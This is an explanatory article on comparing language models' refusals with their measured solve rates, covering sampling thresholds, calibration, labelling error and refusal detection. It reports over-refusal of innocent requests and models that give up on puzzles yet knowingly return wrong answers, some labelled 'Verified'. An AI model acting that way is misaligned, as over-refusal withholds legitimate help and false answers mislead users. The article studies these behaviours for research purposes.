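# Measuring the gap between what language models refuse and what they can solve

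## What is being compared: a model's refusals and its actual success

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes refuse a question on the grounds that they cannot answer it. Researchers can test whether a refusal was warranted by asking the same model the same question many times, counting the correct answers, and comparing that count with what the model does when it has the option of refusing. A model is over-confident if it answers questions it usually gets wrong, and over-conservative if it refuses questions it usually gets right.

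Arithmetic puzzles such as the Countdown task are a convenient test case. In Countdown, the solver combines a list of numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. *Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) includes an attempt in which a model had to make 17 from 8, 12, 74, 88, 74, 67, 10 and 6, using each number exactly once. After a long search, the model settled on (67 − (8 × 6 + 12 ÷ 6)) + (74 − 74) × (88 − 10). This equals 17 but uses the 6 twice. The model missed this several times in its written check and gave the expression as its final answer. A correct solution exists: 88 − 67 − 10 + 6 + (74 − 74) × (8 + 12).

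A refusal would have left the user without a solution, but it would not have misled them with a false one. Guan and colleagues' training scheme reflects this difference by giving +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. A refusal would therefore have scored one point more than the wrong answer the model gave. If p is the model's chance of success, an attempt scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so refusing scores higher whenever the model is more likely to fail than to succeed.

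Ordinary accuracy scores give a refusal no credit. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. o4-mini is slightly ahead on accuracy, but with +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, it would score −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4. In the paper behind the post, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, as hard exams do with students.

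### Why one attempt is not enough

The failure on the 17 puzzle does not settle whether the model should have refused it, because the same model might solve it on the next try. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how evenly the probabilities are spread. Lowering it concentrates them on the most likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely one. Even at temperature 0, commercial services can return different outputs for the same input, according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. In a long piece of reasoning, one different token near the start can lead to a different approach and a different answer.

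What a model has on a given question is therefore a probability of success, its solve rate. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) defines this quantity as the expected accuracy over all the responses the model could produce, and approximates it with a sample of k responses:

p(q) = E[correct(q, r)] ≈ (1/k) · Σ correct(q, rᵢ)

Here q is the question, each r is a response, and "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Guan and colleagues draw eight responses per Countdown question at temperature 0.6 in their evaluations. If three of the eight are right, the model's estimated solve rate for that question is 0.375.

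A model's solve rate can change with the prompt, the temperature or the limit on reasoning length. *Stop Before You Fail* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes an "operational" capability boundary between the questions a model eventually solves under one fixed setup and those it does not. To compare solve rates with refusals, researchers pick a threshold, often 0.5, and label each question solvable or unsolvable for that model.

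A model can succeed at a task without understanding it. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) credit the researcher Owain Evans with an example. If the task is to name a composite number between 1 and 100, a model that picks integers at random will be right about three times in four. Random guessing is much less likely to solve a Countdown problem with eight numbers.

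### Three reasons to decline

A model may refuse because the question has no answer, because the model can't answer it, or because answering would do harm. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, makes much the same division between the query, the model's knowledge and human values. A solve rate can confirm or refute only the second reason, that the model can't answer the question.

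When a problem has no solution, a model's failure to solve it is not evidence of a weakness in the model. For example, no expression built from 1 and 1 equals 10. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, built a collection of such problems alongside ordinary ones. For Game24, a puzzle in which the target is always 24, their program tries every possible expression in exact fractions and keeps the sets of numbers for which none works. (They call these problems "unsolvable", a word that Guan and colleagues use for questions beyond a particular model.) Before any special training, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, solved 81% of the Game24 puzzles that had a solution but recognised only 17% of the impossible ones. Evidently, a model can be good at finding solutions and still be poor at noticing when there are none. Peng and colleagues therefore train models to use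 one tag for a contradictory problem and another for a problem beyond their capacity.

A model's failure to solve a problem is easy to confuse with the problem having no solution. Guan and colleagues show DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, failing to make 0.3 from 1, 5, 6, 8 and 9. It produced an expression equal to 0.6 and gave the value as 0.3. They suggest that the model should have admitted it could not reach 0.3 with those numbers. That would have been a true report of its own failure but a false statement about the puzzle, because 9 ÷ 5 − (8 + 1) ÷ 6 = 0.3.

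Safety refusals have to be judged by yet another standard. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) observe that most existing classifications of refusals cover what a model should not do and neglect what it cannot do. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) point out in *Alignment for Honesty* that people usually decide what counts as harmful, while what counts as known depends on the model. If a model refuses to give instructions for making a poison but could give flawless ones, its solve rate is near 1, and it would be a mistake to count the refusal as over-conservatism. Safety refusals can still be excessive, but that depends on the probability of harm rather than the solve rate. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe models as overestimating this probability when they refuse innocent requests.

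### Missing knowledge and failed reasoning

A model can be unable to answer a question because it lacks a fact, or because it has everything it needs but still does not reach the answer. Zhang and colleagues call the first limit the knowledge boundary and the second the capability boundary.

A prompt can supply facts that a model lacks. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict its own chance of answering a question correctly. When they asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was founded in 2013, the model predicted an 18% chance. When they put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the prediction rose to 78%.

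Only a hint at the solution would give comparable help with the 17 puzzle, because the question already contains the eight numbers, the target and the rules, and the arithmetic is elementary. The hard part is searching a very large set of combinations without breaking a rule. Guan and colleagues chose Countdown because a failure there cannot come from an obscure fact missing from the training data. Reasoning problems also change when a model can sensibly refuse. A model may have to work on a puzzle for a while before there is any sign that it will fail, so the ideal Guan and colleagues describe is to try, and then to stop. Most practical questions mix the two difficulties, as they acknowledge, and a result from Countdown may not carry over to a legal or medical query that demands both facts and inference.

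### Calibration and discrimination

Some models give a probability that they are right instead of a plain yes or no. These probabilities can be good or bad in two separate ways.

A model is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns to its answers match how often those answers are correct. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) gives the example that when a calibrated model assigns 90% to its answers, 90% of them are correct. Discrimination is whether the model assigns higher probabilities to the questions it can solve than to those it cannot. A model that solves 60% of a test and assigns 60% to every question is perfectly calibrated over the test but has no discrimination. Discrimination can also be perfect when calibration is very poor, as when a model assigns 20% to every question it solves and 10% to every question it fails.

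The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen solved question has a higher figure than a randomly chosen failed one, with a tie counting as half. For example, if three solved questions have figures of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two failed ones have 0.6 and 0.2, the solved question has the higher figure in five of the six pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random figures give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Halving every figure would ruin the calibration without changing the AUROC.

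A refusal comes without a percentage, so this definition of calibration does not apply to it directly. Discrimination does apply, because a model should refuse the questions it would get wrong. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) measures discrimination as the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of answering it wrongly. Bias is separate from discrimination and means a general tendency to answer or to refuse, regardless of the question. A model that refuses nine questions in ten at random is heavily biased towards refusal, but it discriminates no better than one that refuses one in ten at random.

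### How the comparison developed

The starting point was two projects in 2022, neither of which involved refusals. In May, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to state its confidence in its arithmetic answers, either as a percentage or in words such as "medium". The training target was the model's accuracy on each type of question, measured on 100 examples with one answer each. They recognised that this was crude, since 10 × 10 could get a low confidence merely because GPT-3 failed most two-digit multiplications. After training on addition and subtraction, GPT-3's confidence estimates clearly beat a fixed guess on questions with several right answers (a mean squared error of 22.0 against 34.1, on a percentage scale), but did no better than one on multiplication and division (15.5 against 15.3).

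In July, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic set a separate target for each question. They sampled 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, at temperature 1. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the question entered the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". A small component added to the model was trained on these data to output P(IK), the probability that "I know", before the model had produced any answer. The true value of P(IK) is the solve rate, the share of sampled answers that are correct.

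On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864. On arithmetic, which the model had not seen in this training, P(IK) ranked questions even better, with an AUROC of 0.928, but the level of its probabilities was wrong. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 0.194; lower is better, and a constant forecast of one half scores 0.25. Adding arithmetic and other tasks to the training lowered the Brier score to 0.042, while the AUROC rose only to 0.987.

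A high AUROC might still reflect only which questions are hard in general. Kadavath and colleagues checked this by comparing two models of equal size, trained on different data, on questions that only one of them got right. Each model gave a higher P(IK) to the questions it got right than to those the other got right, 0.463 against 0.408 for one model and 0.477 against 0.409 for the other. P(IK) therefore partly reflects the particular model, but the gap of about six points is small, and general difficulty probably accounts for much of the rest.

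Yang and colleagues took the step from forecasts to refusals in December 2023. They sampled ten answers per question, called the share of correct ones "expected accuracy", and trained models to decline questions below a threshold. They also introduced a score for excessive caution, but it compares a model's single answers before and after training, not its refusals with a solve rate. A month later, in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) labelled a TriviaQA question as known only if all ten sampled answers were right. They then sorted a model's responses by whether it knew the answer and whether it refused. They credit both 2022 papers with the idea of sampling several answers per question, but only Kadavath and colleagues had done so.

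All this work on refusals dealt with factual recall. P(IK) had already covered arithmetic, school mathematics and computer code, but refusals themselves had not been studied on reasoning tasks. Peng and colleagues partly addressed this in December 2025 with a training scheme that rewards a refusal on a puzzle only when the model's success rate over several attempts falls below a target. To measure how well a model's refusals match its actual success, Guan and colleagues labelled Countdown puzzles by whether the model solved them more than half the time, then counted how often its refusals agreed with the labels. The puzzles use three to eight numbers, so the difficulty rises step by step while the knowledge required stays the same.

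## Labelling a question solvable by repeated sampling

To label a question, researchers first fix the model, the prompt, the temperature and the maximum response length. They then draw n answers and grade each one. If c answers are correct, the estimated solve rate is c/n, which they compare with a threshold. Guan and colleagues call a question solvable if this rate is above 0.5. With eight answers per question, at least five must be correct, so a question with four correct answers is unsolvable.

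The best sampling temperature depends on how many tries the model gets. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested models on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems with automatic tests. For one of the smaller models, a temperature of 0.2 worked best when the model had one try at each problem. When one success in 100 tries was enough, 0.8 worked best, because a higher temperature makes the tries more varied.

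The labels and the refusals can also come from different decoding settings. Cheng and colleagues drew their ten answers per question at temperature 1, but tested nearly all their models' refusals with greedy decoding, which is equivalent to temperature 0. A model may do better on some questions with one setting than with the other, so a refusal that looks wrong by the label could be right under greedy decoding.

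When attempts have a length limit, an unfinished attempt counts as a failure. Guan and colleagues show an attempt to make 168 from 58, 89, 15, 47, 37, 84, 86 and 70. The model tried different ways of splitting up 168 until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens without an answer. One solution is 58 + 15 + 47 + 37 + 84 + 86 − 89 − 70 = 168. With a higher limit, the model might have found it, and the question might have received a different label.

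Zhang and colleagues set the token limit separately for each model, from 32,000 for QwQ-32B to 128,000 for GPT-oss-20B. They generate one greedy answer per question and label the question by that answer. This shows what the model does under those conditions, but it does not distinguish a question the model would solve nine times in ten with sampling from one it would solve six times in ten.

Countdown is easy to grade because a short program can evaluate the expression and check which numbers it uses. Trivia is harder to grade because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Cheng and colleagues check whether the reference answer appears anywhere in the response. They cite earlier work in which this method agreed with human graders about 90% of the time on TriviaQA and more than 80% of the time on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. The method can mark a response correct when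 it mentions the right name but gives another as its final answer, and it can mark a correct answer wrong when the spelling isn't listed.

Wrongful rejections matter most when a question counts as solvable only if every sampled answer is graded correct. If a grader rejected one correct answer in twenty at random, a question that the model always answers correctly would pass all ten gradings only about 60% of the time. Real grading errors are probably less random, since a spelling missing from the list of accepted answers will be rejected every time the model uses it.

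### Half, all or any

Cheng and colleagues sampled ten answers per question, so they could have set the threshold at any tenth from 0.1 to 1.0. They chose 1.0 for simplicity, so a model "knows" an answer only if all ten attempts are correct. Llama-2-7b-chat, a small chat model from Meta, met this standard on 45% of their TriviaQA test questions and 25% of those from Natural Questions.

Suppose a question has a solve rate of 0.7. The chance of ten correct answers in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, so Cheng and colleagues' rule would almost always label it "unknown". A rule that requires more than half of eight answers to be correct would label it solvable 81% of the time, and a rule that requires at least one correct answer in ten would do so more than 99.99% of the time (1 − 0.3¹⁰). The table gives the chance of a "solvable" label for a range of solve rates.

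| True solve rate | At least 5 of 8 correct | 10 of 10 correct | At least 1 of 10 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 2.7% | under 0.1% | 94% |
| 0.40 | 17% | under 0.1% | 99% |
| 0.60 | 59% | 0.6% | over 99.9% |
| 0.70 | 81% | 2.8% | over 99.9% |
| 0.90 | 99.5% | 35% | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | over 99.9% | 90% | over 99.9% |

A question with a solve rate of 0.93 has an even chance of passing the ten-out-of-ten rule. Under the one-in-ten rule, a question with a solve rate of 0.07 has the same chance. A model that answers a question it gets right seven times in ten is therefore over-confident under the ten-out-of-ten rule but not under the one-in-ten rule. Rates of over-confidence from two studies are comparable only if the studies use similar rules.

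The one-in-ten rule is a case of pass@k, the usual measure for models that write code. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds, which for a question with solve rate p is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Codex, the main model of Chen, Tworek and colleagues, solved 28.8% of the programming problems in HumanEval with one try per problem and 70.2% with 100. Their paper shows three problems with solve rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With ten tries, the chances of at least one success are nearly 100%, 84% and 5%. With 100 tries, the chance for the hardest problem rises to 39%.

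Running k tries and noting whether any succeeds gives a very noisy estimate of pass@k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues instead draw a larger number of answers, n = 200, and count the c correct ones. They then work out what share of all possible sets of k answers would contain at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k from the n − c wrong answers. The formula is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions equals the true value.

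The simpler method of putting the estimated solve rate into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives a result that is too low on average. For example, if a question has a solve rate of 0.5 and n and k are both 2, the true pass@2 is 0.75. Both answers are wrong a quarter of the time, one is right half the time, and both are right a quarter of the time. The simpler method gives 0, 0.75 and 1 in these cases, which averages 0.625. The unbiased formula gives 0, 1 and 1, which averages 0.75.

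When k is 1, the formula reduces to c/n, the estimated solve rate. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), a paper on code generation in several programming languages, uses this estimate as its main measure.

Counting any success makes sense for code because automatic tests can pick out the program that works, but someone who asks a trivia question usually gets one answer and no way to test it. The rule is also easy to pass by luck. A model that guesses at random among four options has a solve rate of 0.25 and a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of at least one success in ten tries. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same figure for a model with 50 correct programs out of 200. The any-of-ten rule would therefore label nearly every multiple-choice question solvable for a model that only guesses, and the model would seem over-conservative if it answered "I don't know".

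A single threshold also treats a question at 0.55 like one at 0.99. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Capabilities of Thought*, use three bands instead. A task is "completely feasible" if the model's accuracy is above 90%, "completely infeasible" if it is below 10%, and "partially feasible" in between. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, multiplication was completely feasible for products up to about 220,000 and completely infeasible for products above 2 million. Planning solutions to mathematical problems in words was completely feasible for problems of fewer than two steps and completely infeasible for those of more than four.

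Combining several answers to each question into one raised accuracy markedly in the middle band but brought no improvement in the bottom band. This fits a simple calculation, in which a majority of nine independent answers is correct 90% of the time at a solve rate of 0.7 but almost never at 0.05. The middle band therefore holds questions on which a single answer is unreliable but combining several helps.

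These bands describe levels of difficulty rather than single questions. An accuracy of 50% at one level could mean that the model solves every question half the time, or that it solves half the questions every time. Only in the second case could the model refuse the questions it fails without losing any correct answers. Judging individual refusals would require applying the bands to each question. *RBF++* (2025) extends the framework to reasoning models and to tasks that include images.

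### What a wrong answer costs

A threshold of 0.5 may look neutral, but it follows from a particular view of what errors cost. Suppose a correct answer scores a, a refusal r and a wrong answer w. An attempt with solve rate p scores pa + (1 − p)w on average, and this is more than r whenever

p > (r − w) / (a − w)

Guan and colleagues' training rewards are +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, which give a threshold of (0 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.5. The "reliability score" they use for evaluation gives 1, 0.5 and 0 for the same outcomes. Its threshold is also 0.5, so both scores are consistent with their labels. In general, if a correct answer scores 1, a refusal c and a wrong answer 0, answering has the higher expected score when p is above c. One of the training schemes they compare with their own keeps +1 and −1 but gives +0.5 for a refusal. This raises the threshold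 to 0.75, so a model trained under that scheme would get a higher expected reward by refusing some questions that they label solvable.

In their paper for OpenAI, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues work in the other direction, starting from a confidence target t and choosing a penalty that makes answering worthwhile only above it. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. An attempt with probability p of being correct then scores p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) on average, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. For 0.75 the formula gives 3, but the paper prints 2, which would correspond to a target of two thirds.

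With a target of 0, wrong answers carry no penalty, so a model should always guess. This is ordinary right-or-wrong grading. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined used it and gave no credit for "I don't know".

The same formula shows how harmful a wrong answer must be for each labelling rule to be appropriate. The ten-out-of-ten rule has its even point at a solve rate of 0.93, which is the right threshold if a wrong answer does about 14 times as much harm as a correct one does good. That might suit a question about a drug dose, but it seems far too strict for a pub quiz. The one-in-ten rule is appropriate if a wrong answer does only about 7% as much harm as a correct one does good.

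Kalai and colleagues want evaluations to state the confidence target in the instructions. Otherwise it is unclear how sure a model should be before answering, and no single policy will be best for every user. The same concern applies to judging refusals. In one of their experiments, Cheng and colleagues tell the model to reply "I don't know" if it does not know the answer. A model with a 70% chance of being right could reasonably answer under that instruction, but the ten-out-of-ten rule will almost always label the question unknown. Part of the measured over-confidence may therefore come from using two different meanings of "know".

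### Errors in the labels

Even with a sensible threshold, a small sample will mislabel some questions. For a question with solve rate p, the chance of exactly c correct answers out of n is C(n, c) · pᶜ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᶜ. If the label "solvable" requires at least five correct answers out of eight, a question with a solve rate of 0.6 has a 41% chance of being labelled "unsolvable", while a question with a solve rate of 0.4 has a 17% chance of being labelled "solvable".

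The two error rates differ because of ties. Each question has a 23% chance of getting exactly four correct answers out of eight, and the "above 0.5" rule labels every tie unsolvable. Without the ties, both error rates would be 17%. A rule of "at least 0.5" would swap the two error rates.

Suppose a model estimates its solve rates exactly and is given equal numbers of both questions. With a threshold of 0.5, it behaves perfectly if it answers every question at 0.6 and refuses every question at 0.4. The labels would still count 41% of its answers as over-confident and 17% of its refusals as over-conservative. It would appear 2.3 times as over-confident as over-conservative, purely because of how the rule treats ties. With nine answers per question there are no ties, and both error rates are 27%.

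The two example questions are close to the threshold, but the effect also appears when solve rates vary widely. If they were spread evenly from 0 to 1, then with eight answers per question the perfect model would appear over-confident on 9.6% of all questions and over-conservative on 4.1%. With nine answers, both figures would be 6.2%. The effect would be much smaller for a model that solves most questions nearly always or nearly never, since few of its questions would be close to the threshold.

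A confidence interval shows how little eight answers reveal about one question. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for small samples, is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the observed share of correct answers and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Five correct answers out of eight, the lowest score that earns the label "solvable", give an interval from 0.31 to 0.86. Only with seven or eight correct answers is the whole interval above 0.5. Even ten out of ten leaves room for a solve rate as low as 0.72.

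To reduce the error to 5% for a question with solve rate p, researchers need roughly 1.645² · p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)² answers. That is about 15 answers for p = 0.7, about 65 for p = 0.6, and nearly 270 for p = 0.55. Guan and colleagues' trained versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, averaged between 6,000 and 9,000 tokens per response on eight-number puzzles, so 65 answers would take 400,000 to 600,000 tokens per puzzle.

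Errors close to the threshold have small consequences for a user. If a correct answer scores +1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1, refusing a question with a solve rate of 0.6 loses 0.2 points on average, compared with 0.9 points at a solve rate of 0.95. A plain tally of over-conservative refusals counts each of these refusals as one error, so it gives doubtful labels as much weight as clear ones.

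### Better labels for the same effort

The easiest improvement is to sample an odd number of answers per question. This makes labelling errors equally likely for questions whose solve rates are equally far above and below 0.5, but it barely reduces the total number of errors.

Adding an "undecided" label reduces labelling errors. With eight answers per question, researchers could call a question solvable if six or more are correct, unsolvable if two or fewer are, and undecided otherwise. A question with a solve rate of 0.6 would then be labelled unsolvable only 5% of the time. But 63% of such questions would be undecided and drop out of the comparison, while fewer than 4% of questions with a solve rate of 0.9 would. The remaining questions would be mostly clear cases, so any rate of over-confidence or over-conservatism would no longer describe the whole test.

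Researchers can keep the undecided questions by sampling more answers to them. One method is to continue sampling until the correct answers outnumber the wrong ones by eight, or the reverse. For a solve rate of 0.6, this produces the wrong label about 4% of the time and takes 37 answers on average, compared with 65 for a fixed sample with a 5% error rate. A question with a solve rate of 0.9 needs only about ten. Researchers should extend the sampling on both sides of the threshold, because resampling only the questions that narrowly failed would create a new bias towards "solvable".

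The answers that set the label should also be separate from the response that researchers judge. Suppose a question has a solve rate of 0.6, and one of the eight answers used to label it is also the response being judged. If that answer is wrong, the question is labelled unsolvable 58% of the time, but if it is correct, only 29% of the time. Luck on one answer therefore affects whether the model is judged right to have attempted the question. With a separate response, the question is labelled unsolvable 41% of the time, whether that response is right or wrong.

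If the model can refuse while researchers sample answers for the label, each refusal counts as a failure and lowers the estimated solve rate. A model that refused a question in five of eight runs could answer correctly in at most three, so the question would be labelled "unsolvable", which would seem to justify the refusals. Researchers can avoid this circularity by using forced answers, where the model has no option to refuse.

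### Hard puzzles and impossible ones

If a model fails a puzzle every time, more sampling will not show whether the puzzle is hard or has no solution. One valid solution proves that it is answerable. Guan and colleagues show their specially trained model giving up on a puzzle with the numbers 99, 68, 52, 37, 65, 8, 90 and 44 and the target 151, reporting that none of its attempts had worked. Their reference solution, (65 + 90) + (44 − 8 × (52 + 37)) ÷ (99 + 68), does equal 151, so the puzzle was hard for the model but not impossible. Reference solutions also need checking, because in another example in the paper the target is again 151 but the expression given as the solution equals 125.

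To prove that a puzzle has no solution, a program has to rule out every candidate. Four numbers can be put in 24 orders, grouped with brackets in 5 ways and joined by operations in 4³ = 64 ways, which makes 7,680 expressions. Six numbers allow about 31 million and eight numbers about 283 billion, although many of these are duplicates, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3. A complete search therefore takes very little computation for the smallest puzzles and a great deal for the largest.

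Peng and colleagues run their search for Game24, part of a collection called UnsolvableQA, on sets of four to six numbers from 1 to 13. The search uses exact fractions, so rounding can't make it miss a solution. For example, 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) is exactly 24, but ordinary computer arithmetic rounds 8 ÷ 3 and gives a result slightly below 24. A program that checked for exactly 24 could then wrongly label the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8 unsolvable.

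A Hamiltonian path visits every point of a network exactly once, and a Hamiltonian cycle also returns to its start. Peng and colleagues translate the problem of finding either one into a logical formula and run a SAT solver, a program that determines whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies the formula. They make impossible versions by removing links that every route needs. For Hitori, a puzzle about shading squares in a grid of numbers, they add conflicting requirements and use a constraint solver. For mazes, they block a junction that all valid routes share and check with a complete search that no route remains.

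Competition mathematics has no such solver. For problems from the AIME, an American contest for school students, Peng and colleagues start with a problem DeepSeek-Reasoner can solve. DeepSeek-Reasoner then plans a contradiction, either between the problem's conditions or with a basic mathematical rule, and a language model writes a new problem that contains it.

In one example, the original task is to find the greatest four-digit number N that becomes divisible by 7 whenever one of its digits is changed to 1. The answer is 5694, since 1694, 5194, 5614 and 5691 are all multiples of 7. The altered problem calls the first digit of N Q and the number formed by its last three digits R, and adds the condition that N and Q + R leave the same remainder on division by 7. For 5694, Q + R is 5 + 694 = 699. Dividing by 7 leaves a remainder of 3 for 5694 and 6 for 699, so no number meets all the conditions.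 A model has to do most of the original work before it can notice the contradiction.

To check an altered problem, Peng and colleagues give it to DeepSeek-R1 without comment. If the model misses the contradiction, they show it the plan and ask again, and they discard any problem that it still does not recognise as impossible. This second check is weaker evidence than a complete search, because the model can read in the plan what it is meant to find. They also check the final test set by hand.

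The test set contains 458 problems with a solution and 441 without. Gemini-3, a Google model, recognised between 90% and 100% of the impossible problems in each type of puzzle, but only 21% of those based on the AIME, even though it solved 95% of the ordinary AIME problems. The contradictions may be harder to notice in the AIME problems, or some of the labels may be wrong. The manual check makes wrong labels less likely, but it does not give the certainty that a solver would.

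With puzzles of both types, researchers can use a solver to set aside the impossible ones and then sample answers to the rest. A model has no solver's verdict to go on, so it has to weigh the chance that a puzzle is impossible against its own chance of solving it. Peng and colleagues work out what their training rewards encourage it to do. Let u be the probability that the puzzle is impossible, and p the model's solve rate if it is not. A correct solution or a correct verdict of "impossible" earns 1, a wrong solution earns 0, and a false verdict of "impossible" earns ρ, which is zero or negative. An attempt then scores (1 − u)p on average, and a verdict of "impossible" scores u + (1 − u)ρ. It pays to attempt the puzzle when

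u < (p − ρ) / (1 + p − ρ)

With no penalty for a false verdict and a solve rate of 0.1, the limit is 0.09. A weak model would then do best to call a puzzle impossible even if it estimated only a 10% chance that the puzzle had no solution. With ρ = −0.5, the value Peng and colleagues chose, the limit rises to 0.375.

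## Detecting refusals and finding out what they hide

Sampled answers show what a model can do with a question. To compare this with what the model does when refusing is an option, researchers have to decide which responses are refusals and find out whether the model could have answered the questions it refused.

### Phrases, tags and judges

The simplest method is to search each response for fixed phrases. Guan and colleagues look for wording such as "Sorry, I can't solve the problem", which suits a model they have trained to refuse in those words. Other models word their refusals in many ways. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks, tested a list of 31 phrases on 200 responses that two people had labelled. The list found 53 of the 94 refusals and missed the rest mostly because their wording was indirect. It wrongly flagged only four other responses. A language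 model trained to recognise refusals found 87 of the 94 but wrongly flagged 13 other responses.

Missed refusals bias the comparison toward over-confidence, because a refusal contains no correct answer and a grader will usually record it as a wrong one. If a model had rightly refused 94 questions in these words, the phrase list would have caused 41 of the refusals to be counted as over-confidence.

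Phrase lists can do better than this. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), phrase matching agreed with human labels on 90.0% of responses and a trained classifier on 96.3%. Both figures exclude the roughly 11% of responses on which the annotators disagreed, probably the hardest ones. Both studies also concern safety refusals, and a detector that works on "I can't help with that" may fail on responses to a puzzle. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) warns that classifiers trained on general data may miss the way a particular application refuses.

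Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by telling the model how to refuse. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan and colleagues instruct the model to write its answer between two tags, or UNANSWERED if it declines. A program then looks for that exact string. Because models sometimes don't follow the format, a grading model (GPT-4o-mini) sorts the remaining responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted.

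A refusal code can also include the reason for refusing. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) gave models passages with deliberate defects and a separate refusal code for each kind of defect, such as missing or contradictory information. When OpenAI's GPT-4o should have refused a question about a single passage, it failed to do so only 4.3% of the time, but it chose the right code only 54.1% of the time. The codes are therefore more reliable for detecting that a model refused than for identifying what was wrong with the passage.

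The third method is to ask a general-purpose language model, known as a judge, whether a response is a refusal. A judge can recognise refusals with unusual wording, but researchers have to measure its accuracy for each use. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline questions they should not answer, the judge Llama 3.3 70B was correct for 94% of the responses it labelled as abstentions, but it missed a quarter of the actual abstentions.

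### Responses that are hard to code

A judge's verdicts also depend on its instructions, which differ between papers on how to treat hedged answers. Suppose a model is asked the colour of a sofa and replies, "I'm not sure, but most likely red." The instructions in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) count "Most likely red" as an answer. Those in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) count being unsure as an abstention. Pan and colleagues' grader ignores the hedge and marks the answer right or wrong. This rule is the most useful for comparing refusals with solve rates, because the user has received an answer and may act on it.

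Some hedges contain no answer to the question. In *MARO*, Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested systems that answer questions from Korean policy reports. They asked one system for the city of Cheongju's 2024 budget for an on-demand bus service. It said that the reports did not give the figure, then described subsidies for ordinary buses in 2019 and 2020. The researchers code such responses as "hedges", separate from both refusals and answers. In one run on ten questions that the reports could not answer, this system gave no clean refusals, nine hedges and one answer. Its refusal rate was therefore 90% if hedges count as refusals and 0% if they do not.

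A response may also combine partial progress with an admission of failure. On the puzzle with the target 151, Guan and colleagues' trained model put an expression worth 89 under the heading "Final Correct Expression". It then wrote that this was not 151 and added, "Sorry, I can't solve this problem. Here is how far I got". A phrase search would code the response as a refusal, while a program that extracts the expression would code it as a wrong answer. The untrained model headed its last expression "Final Correct Expression (Verified)" and added "Still not 151". A search for the usual refusal phrases would miss this admission. A workable rule is to code a response as a refusal if it ends without offering any answer as correct.

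Output cut off at the token limit counts as a failure, but it contains neither an answer nor a refusal, so it doesn't give the user a false solution. Reporting unfinished responses separately would keep them from inflating measured over-confidence. In rare cases, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got stuck "thinking forever" on *ReasoningWeekly* (2025), a set of general-knowledge word puzzles.

The same study found models that gave up on a puzzle and knowingly returned a wrong answer. If the words "I give up" appear only in the reasoning, the user still receives an answer. A refusal detector should therefore search only the final response.

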